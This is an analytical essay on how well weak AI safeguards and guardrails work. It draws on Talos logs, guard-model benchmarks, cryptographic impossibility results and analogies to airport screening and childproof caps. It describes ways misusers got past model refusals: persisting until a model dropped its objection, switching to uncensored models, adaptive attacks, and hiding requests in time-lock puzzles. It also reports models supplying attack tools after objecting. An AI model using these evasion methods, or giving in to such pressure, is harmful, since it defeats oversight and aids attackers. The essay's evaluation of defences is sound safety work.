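Neither test involved real misusers. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, examined prompts from people who had used AI coding tools for hacking, fraud and other attacks. The tools save prompts in files, which these users had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

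Talos concluded that the safeguards "did not provide much protection". Most of the users got the models to cooperate without any sophisticated technique, across different models and platforms. Some were clearly beginners. One wanted software for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many hijacked devices. This user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions already but understood little of the code. The model began to object once the purpose became clear, but it had already delivered a basic working tool. In another case, the model correctly warned a bulk mailer that the mailer's messages were close to phishing, but later dropped the objection.

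Misuse is hard to filter in this area because security professionals make many of the same requests. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the models have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. A filter strict enough to stop the beginners would also block much of that work, so these results may be weak evidence of how well filters handle requests that have no legitimate use.

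The logs can't show whether weak filters stop lazy misusers, because Talos could only study people who had kept going long enough to leave something behind. In the earlier example, 630 of the 1,000 people gave up. They built no attack tools and ran no servers, so investigators would have had little reason to find them or read their prompts. The logs would come from the other 370, and nearly every one would show a filter that had failed. If nobody had given up, the logs would come from all 1,000 and look much the same. To work out how many people the filters stopped, investigators would also need to know how many had tried.

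The logs are evidence against one version of the friction argument, that getting past a filter takes skills most people lack, because beginners got past the filters. Talos found that skill mattered later, when beginners ended up with limited tools that they could hardly improve and experts built sophisticated ones. The operator with the televisions had to keep arguing with the model to get each fault fixed, so the safeguard still slowed the work after it had failed to prevent the tool. Axios reports that one hacker of modest programming ability nevertheless used AI to build a system that scanned 9,180 computers and took passwords and source code from 54 systems.

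The remaining argument is that weak filters stop people who have little motivation. Buying a second pack of paracetamol takes no skill, yet the UK limit on pack sizes probably still saved lives, because people who overdose on impulse often take what is at hand. Some misuse of AI is similar, such as seeing a stranger's photo and asking a chatbot to undress them. People who spend many sessions building an attack tool or a mailing operation have already shown that they will put up with obstacles. The paracetamol evidence therefore supports filters against impulsive misuse much more than against planned crime.

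### Giving up or going elsewhere

Even someone who stops using one product may carry on with another. In one case Talos describes, a user abandoned a model that refused and turned to an uncensored one, which complied. The first company's records would show a successful block and no further attempts. Moving harm elsewhere without preventing it is called displacement, as distinct from deterrence, which makes the person give up.

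Suicide researchers have studied displacement for decades and found that its size varies widely. Steeg and colleagues cite one review of barriers at bridges and cliffs that found deaths fell 86% at the protected sites and rose 44% at sites nearby, though the total still fell. A separate analysis of seven studies estimated a 46% rise at other sites, but the estimate was so uncertain that there may have been no rise. When countries removed the poison from household gas, deaths by other methods rose in eight of the 13 countries with usable figures. For limits on medicines, the most thorough review found no sign that people switched to other methods.

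*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows how misuse can spread to other places online. It examines three forums after the closure of one of the most notorious sites for sexual deepfakes, which came about a week after a US law against such images became almost certain to pass. The study compares each forum's deepfake sections with its sections for other kinds of pornography, to account for growth across the whole forum. Deepfake sharing and requests rose on all three forums relative to the other sections, and some of the forums also gained new contributors.

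That is good evidence that some of the activity moved elsewhere, but not that all of it did. The rise on three forums could be much smaller than the activity that disappeared with the site. People who join a dedicated deepfake site are also more committed than the casual misusers a weak filter is meant to stop, and closing a site is a harsher measure than filtering it.

The restrictions on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, might have been a better test, since many users were making such images with very little effort. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that in early January 2026 the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour from Grok's account on X. On January 9 Grok's developer, xAI, limited image generation on X to paying users, and a few days later announced further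 restrictions for everyone.

But there is no matching count for the weeks that followed. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives only proportions. In the nonprofit's samples from X, images of people in minimal clothing fell from about half of the total in late December to below 10% on January 13 and 14. The number of these images on X very likely fell too, since fewer people could now generate images there. The researchers also found that Grok's own website and app could produce far more explicit images than X, and Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the app still let people generate images without paying. These figures don't show how many users stopped and how many switched to the app, so the case doesn't show whether the restrictions reduced total harm.

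Cybercriminals have alternatives to uncensored models. Some of the hackers in the Talos logs seemed to be using stolen business accounts, according to Axios. Stolen accounts save hackers from paying and help them deal with a company's ability to trace an account to its owner or close it. Their use shouldn't be attributed to filters, because someone who reaches a commercial model through a stolen account may still face its filters.

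A filter can still be useful when it pushes people to another model. The other model may be less capable or more expensive, and some people lose interest while looking for it. In the example of 1,000 people, the 270 who were caught but carried on would do less harm if they had to use a worse tool. But the filter makes no difference to an attacker who already has a suitable uncensored model.

To tell deterrence from displacement, researchers would have to count harm both where the filter operates and where people might go instead. If a filter leads to 1,000 fewer harmful images a day on one service but 200 more on its competitors, displacement has cancelled a fifth of the benefit. It is hard to know what would have happened otherwise, which is why Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used other sections of the same forums as a comparison.

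An AI company could learn part of the answer by turning on a new filter for a random half of its users and recording how many blocked users try again, how many succeed, and how many never repeat the request. This would be much better than counting blocks, since one persistent user can cause a hundred of them. It would still leave out whatever the users did on other services.

To tell whether a weak filter stops misuse or just moves it to other services, researchers have to start by counting victims. Schools and helplines hear about fake nude images, and companies discover break-ins, whichever model the culprit used. If some countries introduced a filter earlier than others and reports fell there first, the most likely explanation would be deterrence. If reports stayed level while the filtered service recorded far less misuse, most of the misuse had probably moved elsewhere.

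## Do weak safeguards make people less careful?

A filter can change the behavior of the people it is supposed to protect. A programmer who believes a filter screens an AI agent's commands may skim the agent's work, give it access to more files or stop making backups. If enough people do this, total harm may not fall, even if the filter blocks many harmful actions. This worry is much older than AI, and most of the evidence on it comes from airports, cars, face masks and medicine bottles.

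### Feeling safe and being safe

Bruce Schneier, who coined the term "security theater", is more sympathetic to the practice than the name suggests. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) distinguishes actual security from the feeling of security. Actual security depends on how likely each danger is and how well the countermeasures work. The feeling is people's reaction to both, and they can feel more or less secure than they are.

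Schneier's main example is a maternity ward where every newborn wore a radio tag that set off an alarm at the door. Abductors had taken about 233 babies in the United States in 22 years. With about four million births a year, the risk to any one baby was about 1 in 375,000, while the risk of dying in infancy was 1 in 145. Schneier concluded that the tags were mainly there to reassure mothers when staff took their babies away for tests. He approved, because mothers overestimate the danger of abduction and a cheap tag brings their fear closer to the real risk. He also defended the National Guard troops who stood in airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because they reassured nervous travelers even though they added little security.

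This is only a partial defense. Schneier still thinks most security theater is a bad trade, because it costs money, takes time and restricts freedom, and he thinks too much of it makes people feel safer than they are. So whether a measure misleads people depends on what they believed beforehand. A guardrail (a filter around a language model) might usefully calm a manager who thinks any chatbot will leak the company's secrets. But it could do real damage if it makes another manager confident enough to give an agent the password to a live database.

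Schneier also explains why organizations keep buying measures that do little. In another essay from 2007, for *IEEE Security and Privacy*, he argues that the people who pay for security respond only to the risks they perceive. They also have to consider users and staff, so a measure's effectiveness plays a minor part in the decision, and he thinks it should. A hospital without bracelets might have to defend itself in court, where abduction statistics would be a poor answer to a distraught mother. Sellers respond to the same fears. When Volvo offered a car key that tells the owner whether someone is inside the car, Schneier bet on his blog that it would sell. Even without lying, a seller may gain more by making a measure visible than by making it work better, because buyers can see that it exists but rarely learn its miss rate.

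### Airport checkpoints under test

Airport checkpoints are the standard example of security theater. The United States has required them since 1973, and government agents posing as passengers have tested them for decades. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, screeners missed 13% of hidden test objects in 1978 and about 20% in 1987. Since 1997 the government has kept the results secret.

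In 2015 a much worse number leaked from covert tests that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had run on the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which now operates the checkpoints. At a hearing that July, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Aviation Security Challenges* (2016), the committee's chairman said that the screening had been "wrong 96 percent of the time". Roth, the inspector general, could not discuss the figure in public, but in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (2015) he called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across eight airports. His testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. A further round of tests, summarized in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness*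 (2017), again found weaknesses in both the equipment and the screeners' performance.

The older rates come from tests with standard objects such as guns, while the 96% refers to explosives, so these figures don't mean that screeners went from catching 80% of dangerous objects to catching 4%. GAO had already criticized the aviation regulator for combining results for standard objects and simulated bombs into one detection rate for carry-on bags. Simulated bombs are harder to spot, and in 1999 the regulator ran fewer tests with them and more with standard objects, so the rate improved although the screeners had not. A company could inflate an AI filter's score in the same way by adding easy prompts to the test.

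Checkpoints were still useful despite the 2015 results. From 1990 to 1999, screeners found nearly 23,000 firearms, which led to more than 9,400 arrests. Some passengers had brought a dangerous object by accident. The checkpoints were therefore like a weak safeguard, stopping many ordinary guns but, at least in 2015, very few hidden explosives. It is unfair to call the part that worked "theater", but travelers who trusted screeners to find a bomb were badly mistaken.

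Visible checks may also deter some attackers from trying, and no test can count the attacks prevented this way. GAO says the checkpoints are meant to "prevent or deter". At the 2015 rate, screeners would find about one hidden bomb in 25. That may be enough to deter a smuggler with a lot to lose, but probably not someone prepared to die. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an article on Schneier's website, says the checkpoints before 2001 probably did little to stop hijackers but kept the public willing to fly. It describes hijackings as rare both before and after the checkpoints were introduced, while GAO says they were increasing before 1973. Neither gives a count of hijackings, so the size of the deterrent effect is unclear.

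Deterrence works best when attackers overestimate the check, which is one reason to keep a high miss rate secret. But then everyone else is likely to overestimate it too, including the people in charge. In the clearest case of misplaced trust at US airports, TSA itself took less care. It sent some randomly chosen passengers through its faster lanes without assessing their risk, and relied on other layers of security to make up for it. Roth told senators that those layers were often missing.

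### How much carelessness would cancel a safeguard?

Risk compensation happens when a behavior that makes a harm less likely leads people into another behavior that makes it more likely. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes this from risk homeostasis, a bolder theory in which people adjust their behavior until they return to a preferred level of perceived risk. If homeostasis were complete and people judged risks correctly, no safeguard they noticed would make them safer. Risk compensation requires only that the change in behavior offset some of the safeguard's benefit.

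Carelessness cancels a safeguard's entire benefit only if it causes as many new accidents as the safeguard prevents. If a bottle cap keeps out half of the children who get hold of the bottle, the benefit disappears when careless storage doubles the number of children who get hold of it. That number would have to rise tenfold for a cap that keeps out nine in ten, but only by about 11% for a cap that keeps out one in ten. Because people respond to the protection they think they have, a weak safeguard is most dangerous when they believe it is strong.

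Taking more risk isn't always a mistake. The economist Sam Peltzman, who made the idea famous in 1975, argued that drivers of safer cars trade some of the extra safety for more intense driving, which they value. Similarly, a developer who knows that a check halves the accident rate might run an agent for twice as many hours and get twice the work done with the same number of accidents. This kind of choice is reasonable unless the developer overestimates the check or the accidents harm someone else.

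Peltzman examined the US government's safety standards for cars, which covered features such as seat belts, and concluded that they had no overall effect. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about HIV prevention, says that later research proved him wrong.

Newer studies from the COVID-19 pandemic had mixed results. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data and the different dates on which US states and counties ordered people to wear masks. People under an order spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more. The researchers couldn't tell whether this raised or lowered transmission overall. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people came closer to someone in a mask, but that compensation was "at best partial". A Dutch study, *No evidence that mask-wearing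 in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, found no compensation. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. A government order can change people's plans for reasons largely unrelated to how safe a mask makes them feel, for example by suggesting that going out is now acceptable.

One laboratory experiment suggests that safety equipment can encourage risk-taking even when it can't make the task any safer. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told volunteers that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet scored higher on a measure of risk-taking. But laboratory scores may not predict injuries on the road. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews studies of real cyclists,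 which disagree. In one, helmets had no effect on speed, while in another only men rode faster with a helmet. A meta-analysis of injuries found that helmets had helped cyclists, with little sign of harmful side effects.

People sometimes take more risks when they feel protected, but these studies give little reason to expect that the added risk will usually cancel the whole benefit of the protection. Whether it does depends on the safeguard and on what people can do differently because of it.

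### Did childproof caps make parents careless?

Child-resistant medicine caps are a closer parallel to AI filters than helmets are, because the person who becomes less careful is not the one who gets hurt. In 1972 the US government began to require these caps on aspirin and some other drugs. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1985) examined poisoning rates before and after the change. It found no downward shift for products with the new caps, and an increase in poisonings from related products without them.

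Viscusi blamed a "lulling effect". Some parents left the caps off because they were a nuisance, or left bottles within reach because they thought a child couldn't open them. Parents also became less careful with medicines in general, which would explain the extra poisonings from products that had no cap. A study of capped bottles alone would miss those poisonings.

The raw figures don't refute Viscusi, even though they look much better for the caps. He was asking whether the caps had produced an additional drop in poisonings, which might have fallen anyway. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, poison control centers recorded a 65% fall in young children's accidental ingestions of aspirin and its substitutes after Congress passed the packaging law in 1970. Deaths among children under five fell from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978.

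The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which issues the packaging rules, tried to answer that question for deaths. Its *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* compares actual death rates with the rates its staff would have expected without the caps. It allows for the general decline in accidental child deaths, changes in how much medicine people used, and a fall in aspirin deaths from overdoses given as treatment.

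| Medicine | Estimated reduction in deaths per million children under five |
|---|---|
| Aspirin | Up to 0.88 |
| Oral prescription medicines | Up to 1.27 |

For prescription medicines, the reduction was up to 45%. The staff estimated that the caps had saved about 700 children across both groups.

Both results could be correct, because one concerns poisonings and the other deaths. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a recent review, describes the packaging mainly as a way to delay a child until an adult can step in. A child slowed by the cap may have swallowed two tablets instead of twenty by the time a parent arrives. If that happened often, deaths would fall even with the same number of poisonings. Smaller packs of paracetamol may have worked in a similar way in Oxford, where overdoses became smaller but not less common.

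Each analysis also has a serious weakness. Viscusi acknowledged he couldn't separate the effect of the caps from other changes in behavior during the 1970s. If families were switching from aspirin to other painkillers, for example, poisonings from those painkillers would have risen even if the caps hadn't made parents less careful. The CPSC was evaluating its own rules, and its estimate depends on projecting what would have happened without them. The estimate also covers only medicines that had the caps, so it can't rule out extra deaths from products that didn't.

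Longer-term data make a large, lasting lulling effect on deaths less likely. For the roughly 30 categories of medicines and household products that now require special packaging, CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972-2018* reports that deaths of children under five fell from 216 in 1972 to about 24 a year in 2016–2018. Better medical care and safer products could explain some of that decline, but the caps probably saved lives, even if some parents became careless. Viscusi wrote that lulling would reduce the caps' benefits and "perhaps" more than cancel them. A column that the Cato Institute quotes makes the much stronger claim that the caps increased the number of poisoned children.

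Two observations are weaker evidence for the lulling effect than they seem. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* reports that more than half of child poisonings involve packaging that meets the standard. But if most dangerous products now come in such packaging, most poisonings will involve it even if it works well. *Comparing closure compliance and ease of use for consumer product packs* notes that some adults leave packs of laundry capsules open or keep them where children can reach. This shows that these adults are careless, but they might have been just as careless without the special closure.

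### The case against AI guardrails

Sander Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, a competition that has collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he says companies buy guardrails after a misleading demonstration. He describes how such a sale goes, though he admits his account is partly speculative. A security chief worried about attacks on the company's AI calls a vendor. The vendor runs an automated attack tool, which always finds something because no current model fully resists attack, and then offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost everything. Schulhoff believes these products don't protect their buyers and "likely make you overconfident".

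His best evidence comes from how vendors test their guardrails. They usually run a fixed list of prompts that were written to beat other models. Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic instead used attacks that adapt to the defense. They broke every defense they tried, and their attacks succeeded far more often than the developers' own figures suggested. Like the aviation regulator, the vendors were reporting results from the easier test.

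Even a filter that really does catch 95% of attempts can do poorly against an attacker. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts give about an even chance of at least one success. At 99%, which Schulhoff says some vendors promise, it takes 69 attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually need fewer. The same 95% is very good for accidents, because an agent about to delete the wrong folder by mistake doesn't normally keep trying new versions of the command until one works. A service can also limit attackers by closing an account after a few blocked attempts. Three attempts against the 95% filter give only about a 14% chance of at least one success, although a determined attacker may open another account.

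Schulhoff also points out that no vendor can test every possible prompt, because the number of them has about a million digits. But a vendor can learn how a filter handles ordinary use by testing a random sample of real prompts, just as a pollster interviews a sample of voters. The objection holds only for attackers, who can search for the rare prompts that a sample leaves out.

He rejects the idea that guardrails deter attackers, because people in his live challenges kept going even when a guardrail slowed them down. But they had come to break a guardrail. Someone who types a forbidden request out of boredom and gives up after one refusal is unlikely to enter a hacking competition, so the challenges are weak evidence about casual misuse.

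Schulhoff's advice is more moderate than his title. He tells most companies they don't have much of a problem, because a chatbot without access to private data or other software can do little that its users couldn't do elsewhere. He is more worried about agents that read untrusted messages and can act on them, such as an assistant that reads and sends email. He recommends strict limits on what those agents can access. He also sees some use for narrow guardrails, such as one that keeps a chatbot from discussing competitors. His recommendations address a complaint that Mother Jones (2009) made about critics of airport security, who spent far more time on what was wrong than on what to do. The magazine argued that the public will always demand some response, so experts have to offer one that can compete with security theater. Schulhoff has a financial interest here too, since he sells courses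 and private testing in AI security.

Burt, Maietta and Posniewski make a different criticism in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, published by the privacy association IAPP. They worry less about attackers than about ordinary answers that expose a company to lawsuits. A chatbot may give plausible but wrong medical advice, reveal one customer's details to another or treat a protected group unfairly, all without using a forbidden word. The three writers, who work for the vendor Luminos.AI, say companies often treat guardrails as their main protection instead of a backup. Engineers are short of time, and they can add a filter without retraining the model. Burt and his colleagues write that a company that stops there "may just be managing appearances".

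They are right that an open, unintentional failure can still be hard for a filter to catch, as it was for Claude Code's auto mode. But this is an argument for adding other checks, and they call guardrails useful themselves. They suggest that legal teams ask which risks a guardrail doesn't cover, what evidence there is that it works, and what happens when it fails. A company with good answers is doing more than managing appearances, even if its filter is weak.

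A developer can also tell users that its filter catches only some failures. Anthropic published auto mode's miss rates, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed what their checks may not stop. Such warnings help only if they reach the people who decide how much to trust the product. A programmer who finds auto mode already switched on may never have seen its miss rates.

Neither Schulhoff nor Burt and colleagues offer data on what people do after they install a guardrail. They give good reasons to think that guardrails miss a lot, but the claim that people then take less care is an inference, and the evidence for it comes from other fields. Claude Code users' habit of approving nearly all permission prompts is not evidence for this claim, because those users were neglecting the safeguard itself. Risk compensation would mean neglecting something else because they trusted the safeguard.

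Researchers could test the inference directly by giving developers the same agent-written code with the same planted errors, telling only one randomly chosen group that a filter had already screened it, and counting how many errors each group finds. They could tell a third group about both the screening and the filter's miss rate to see whether disclosing the miss rate prevents overconfidence.

The medicine caps suggest that such a study should also count errors that the filter never checks for. Auto mode, for example, doesn't review an agent's edits inside the project, so a developer who stops reading those edits because auto mode is on has removed the only check on them.

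## What does it show when a filter raises no alarm?

A developer who stops reading an agent's edits because the filter has raised no alarms is treating the lack of alarms as evidence that the edits are safe. Whether this is good evidence depends on which kinds of failure would have triggered an alarm. The filter may miss some kinds much more often than others, and a single overall miss rate can hide those differences.

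### What a pass rules out

In an invented example, a company uses a filter to screen 10,000 AI systems before releasing them. Of every 100 systems, four fail clumsily, one fails subtly and 95 don't fail. The filter catches 90% of the clumsy failures and 5% of the subtle ones, and it never raises a false alarm.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy failures | 400 | 40 |
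| Subtle failures | 100 | 95 |
| Sound systems | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Risk that a system fails | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Risk that a system fails subtly | 1.00% | 0.99% |
| Subtle share of failures | 20% | 70% |

A pass lowers the estimated risk of failure by almost three quarters but hardly changes the estimated risk of a subtle failure. The absence of an alarm is evidence against a failure only to the extent that the failure would have caused one. A clumsy failure gets through one time in ten while a sound system always does, so a pass cuts the odds of a clumsy failure by a factor of ten. A subtle failure gets through 95 times in 100, so a pass is almost no evidence against it.

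In the last row of the table, 70% of the failures found after release are subtle, compared with 20% before. Their share rises because the filter has removed most of the clumsy failures, even though there are slightly fewer subtle ones than before. This is the composition effect. An engineer investigating these failures might mistake it for a sign that the systems had learned to evade the filter. Spell-checkers produce the same effect, since the errors left in a checked document are mostly real words in the wrong place, such as "form" for "from", although the writer makes no more of these than before.

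The subtle share is therefore a bad measure of a filter. A better filter that caught 99% of the clumsy failures would raise the share to 96% while cutting the total from 135 failures to 99. To find out whether systems had started to evade the filter, the engineer would have to count the subtle failures. The composition effect can't raise their number above the original 100, so a clearly higher count would mean that something else had changed. The filter doesn't flag these failures, so someone would have to examine a random sample of systems closely to count them.

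If each subtle failure does ten times as much damage as a clumsy one, perhaps because it goes unnoticed for longer, the filter still prevents 73% of the failures but only 29% of the damage. If false alarms also block 10% of the sound systems, the risk of a subtle failure among the systems that pass rises to 1.09%, which is higher than with no filter. A pass is then weak evidence *for* a subtle failure, because the filter stops sound systems more often than subtly bad ones. A false-alarm rate of 10% is high but plausible, since Unit 42 measured 13.1% on one commercial platform at its strictest settings.

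The same reasoning applies to a filter that stays quiet for a month. At these catch rates, two clumsy failures have only a 1% chance of both slipping through, so a quiet month makes it unlikely that there were two or more. There would have to be 59 subtle failures before a quiet month became less than 5% likely. This assumes the filter has an independent 5% chance of catching each one. If it can't recognize any of them, it will stay quiet however many there are.

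### One score for easy and hard prompts

In the invented example, both catch rates are known. But developers of real filters often publish a single score, which depends heavily on what was in the test.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is a guard model, meaning one trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the 8-billion-parameter version an average F1 score of 90.0 out of 100 on seven English prompt benchmarks. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The model has a strict mode, which treats controversial prompts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The 90.0 average uses the better mode's score on each benchmark, but a customer can't know in advance which mode will do better. Strict mode alone averages about 86.

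Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested the same model and nine other downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones.

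Accuracy is hard to interpret here because it counts harmless prompts allowed as well as harmful ones blocked. Harmless prompts made up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A program that allowed everything would have scored 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of more than 30 points caused by the smaller share of harmless prompts rather than by unfamiliar wording. That change in mix probably explains most of the 27.8-point drop for Google's ShieldGemma-9B, which caught only about a third of harmful prompts overall. It explains very little of Qwen3Guard's drop. Young's figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

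A small drop in accuracy on new prompts is not a good reason to choose a filter that was inaccurate to begin with. Young recommends choosing guard models mainly by how well they keep their accuracy on new prompts. The best by that standard was IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which dropped only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. It also got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. When nearly every prompt in a test is harmful, a program that blocks half of them at random also scores about 50%.

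It isn't clear why Qwen3Guard did so much worse on the new prompts. Young suspects that its training data included some of the public test prompts, but says the study can't prove this. The new prompts were also harder, because most of the public ones state a harmful aim openly, while the new ones give the request a plausible context. The study therefore can't separate the effect of unfamiliar prompts from the effect of subtle ones, which it could have done by also testing new prompts as blunt as the public ones.

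Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, the practice of tricking employees into giving away access. A company's security trainer might well ask that, and a guard model would arguably be right to allow it. Young also expected the new prompts to be difficult when devising them. There are only 145 of them, but the resulting margin of error of about eight points is far too small to explain the drop.

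Even with these reservations, Qwen3Guard's results resemble the invented example. It caught about nine in ten harmful prompts when most of them were blunt, and about a third when they were subtler. Its overall accuracy of 85.3% is that high mostly because Young's test contained nine times as many public prompts as new ones. With equal numbers of each, it would have scored about 62%.

Sometimes the filter doesn't classify the prompt at all. The IBM model answered the prompt like an ordinary chatbot in 11.1% of its responses, and Nvidia's Nemotron guard did so in 13.6%. Some of these answers contained material that the model should have blocked. If the surrounding software stops a prompt only when it receives the word "unsafe", it will let the prompt through.

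### Copies that no longer match

An exact-match filter for copied text can miss near-copies even when it works as designed, so the lack of an alarm can be misleading. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues found near-copies in the output of models behind their own filter and in the output of GitHub's Copilot with its check against public code switched on. Some differed from the original by little more than a misspelled word or a changed capital letter.

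The researchers' own filter checks for runs of ten word-pieces from the training data. After the filter forces the model to change one piece, the model can return to the original passage. Changing about one piece in ten can therefore be enough to pass the filter while leaving most of the passage intact.

The filter made the output much less similar to the originals on average, especially for passages that occur many times in the training data. The researchers called such defenses "necessary but not sufficient". A company gets a false sense of privacy when it finds no exact matches and concludes that its model no longer reveals its training data.

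This goes beyond the composition effect because the filter not only removes obvious copies but also turns some of them into near-copies, so the number of near-copies can rise as well as their share. When the most likely text is unavailable, the model continues with the next most likely text. This doesn't require retraining the model or the model learning anything about the filter. Coding agents can do something similar. In Ji and colleagues' tests, an agent edited a file because the usual command was unavailable.

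As a replacement, Ippolito and colleagues suggested adapting plagiarism detectors, which look for reworded passages as well as identical ones. It is hard to decide how similar is too similar, because code and prose need different standards and a looser definition produces more false alarms. Developers can also try to prevent copying during training by deleting duplicates from the training data. Models mostly memorize what they see repeatedly, but they may still memorize a passage they saw once. Another method, differential privacy, puts a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any single training example. In 2022 it made models noticeably worse, and none of the leading large models used it.

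Jailbreak filters that rely on fixed rules have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues write that such rules can fail on unfamiliar patterns, which trained classifiers handle better. Filters that use a language model to judge messages are good at detecting a wide range of jailbreaks, but they need far more computing power, so a company that screens every message has a strong reason to choose a cheaper filter.

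### When the model has more computing power than the filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that when a filter has much less computing power than the model behind it, there can be harmful prompts that the filter cannot detect.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are scrambled messages that are quick to create and that anyone can open, but only after a fixed amount of computation. Using many computers at once doesn't speed up the opening, because each step needs the result of the step before.

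Suppose a puzzle takes a minute to open, the filter has one second to judge each prompt, and the model can work for several minutes. An attacker locks a harmful request inside the puzzle and puts the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. Until someone opens it, the puzzle is indistinguishable from the random variation in ordinary prompts. The filter can't open it in one second, so it can't tell the harmful prompt from a harmless one. To be useful, the filter must let ordinary prompts through, so it lets the harmful one through too. The model then has time to open the puzzle and follow the request.

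This result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof.
- The filter is significantly faster than the model and, once in use, has no full access to the model's internal workings.
- Harmless prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle among them.
- The model is one that opens the puzzles and obeys what it finds.

The last assumption limits the result most. Ball and colleagues construct such a model to prove that one could exist, and they admit that its behavior may be contrived. They don't prove that every chatbot on the market behaves this way, so Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is broader than the theorem supports. However, the article also reports that researchers inspired by this work got past the filters of several real chatbots.

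A company could also avoid the second assumption by using a strong filter, as Xin and colleagues did when they used OpenAI's o3 to screen prompts for much less capable models. Ball and colleagues reply that someone with a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in the model's place, and would also have to make sure the filter was trustworthy. That objection is fair for the most capable models, but it doesn't apply to a company that wants a cheap model for most of the work and a better one to check it.

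In a separate theorem about filters that examine the model's answers, Ball and colleagues show that even a filter with more computing power than the model can miss harmful answers if the harm isn't apparent from the text. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The proof again relies on a specially constructed model, and also on a specially constructed standard of harm.

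The theorems also contain no miss rates. They rule out only a guarantee that a filter will catch everything, so they could still apply to a filter that stops 99.9% of the attacks people actually attempt. Ball and colleagues argue that contrived weaknesses still deserve attention, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had once seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason to be cautious about attackers, who search for such flaws and profit from them.

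Someone can hide a request from a filter that uses little compute by locking it inside a cryptographic puzzle. Nobody does this by mistake, so it is no reason to doubt that such filters can stop accidents. Auto mode's misses had other causes, such as misjudging what the user had agreed to.

### Do more layers help?

The usual remedy for a filter that lets some failures through is to add another one. Safety engineers often explain this with the Swiss cheese model of the psychologist James Reason, who first published a version of it in 1990. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes it as a series of barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Each barrier is like a slice of cheese with holes that open and close at random, and harm occurs only when the holes in every slice line up.

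Perneger writes that the Swiss cheese model draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". It therefore suits accidents better than attacks, since an attacker can search for holes that line up instead of waiting for them to align by chance. Professionals who use the model disagree about what it implies. Perneger surveyed 85 people, mostly in health care quality and policy, who said they knew it well. Asked how to make a system safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice.

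Adding another filter helps only if it catches failures that the others miss. Suppose three filters each miss 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of failures get past all three. But if half of each filter's misses come from a shared blind spot, covering 10% of all failures, then at least 10% get through. If the filters' misses are independent outside the blind spot, the total is about 10.1%, almost thirteen times the original estimate.

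Misses that overlap like this are called correlated misses, and adding more filters of the same kind doesn't fix them. A fourth filter with the same blind spot would only reduce the total miss rate from 10.1% to 10.0%. A much worse filter that missed half of all failures, including half of those in the blind spot, would reduce it to about 5%.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides enough data to measure the overlap between the dangerous commands a person stops and those a classifier stops. Anthropic reported how often each stopped a dangerous command that the other let through, and the remaining numbers can be calculated from the totals.

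| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode alone stopped 937 of the commands, or 89.0%. Adding the testers' refusals brings the total to only 943, or 89.6%. Correlated misses partly explain why the gain is so small. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, presumably because some commands looked less dangerous to both the testers and auto mode.

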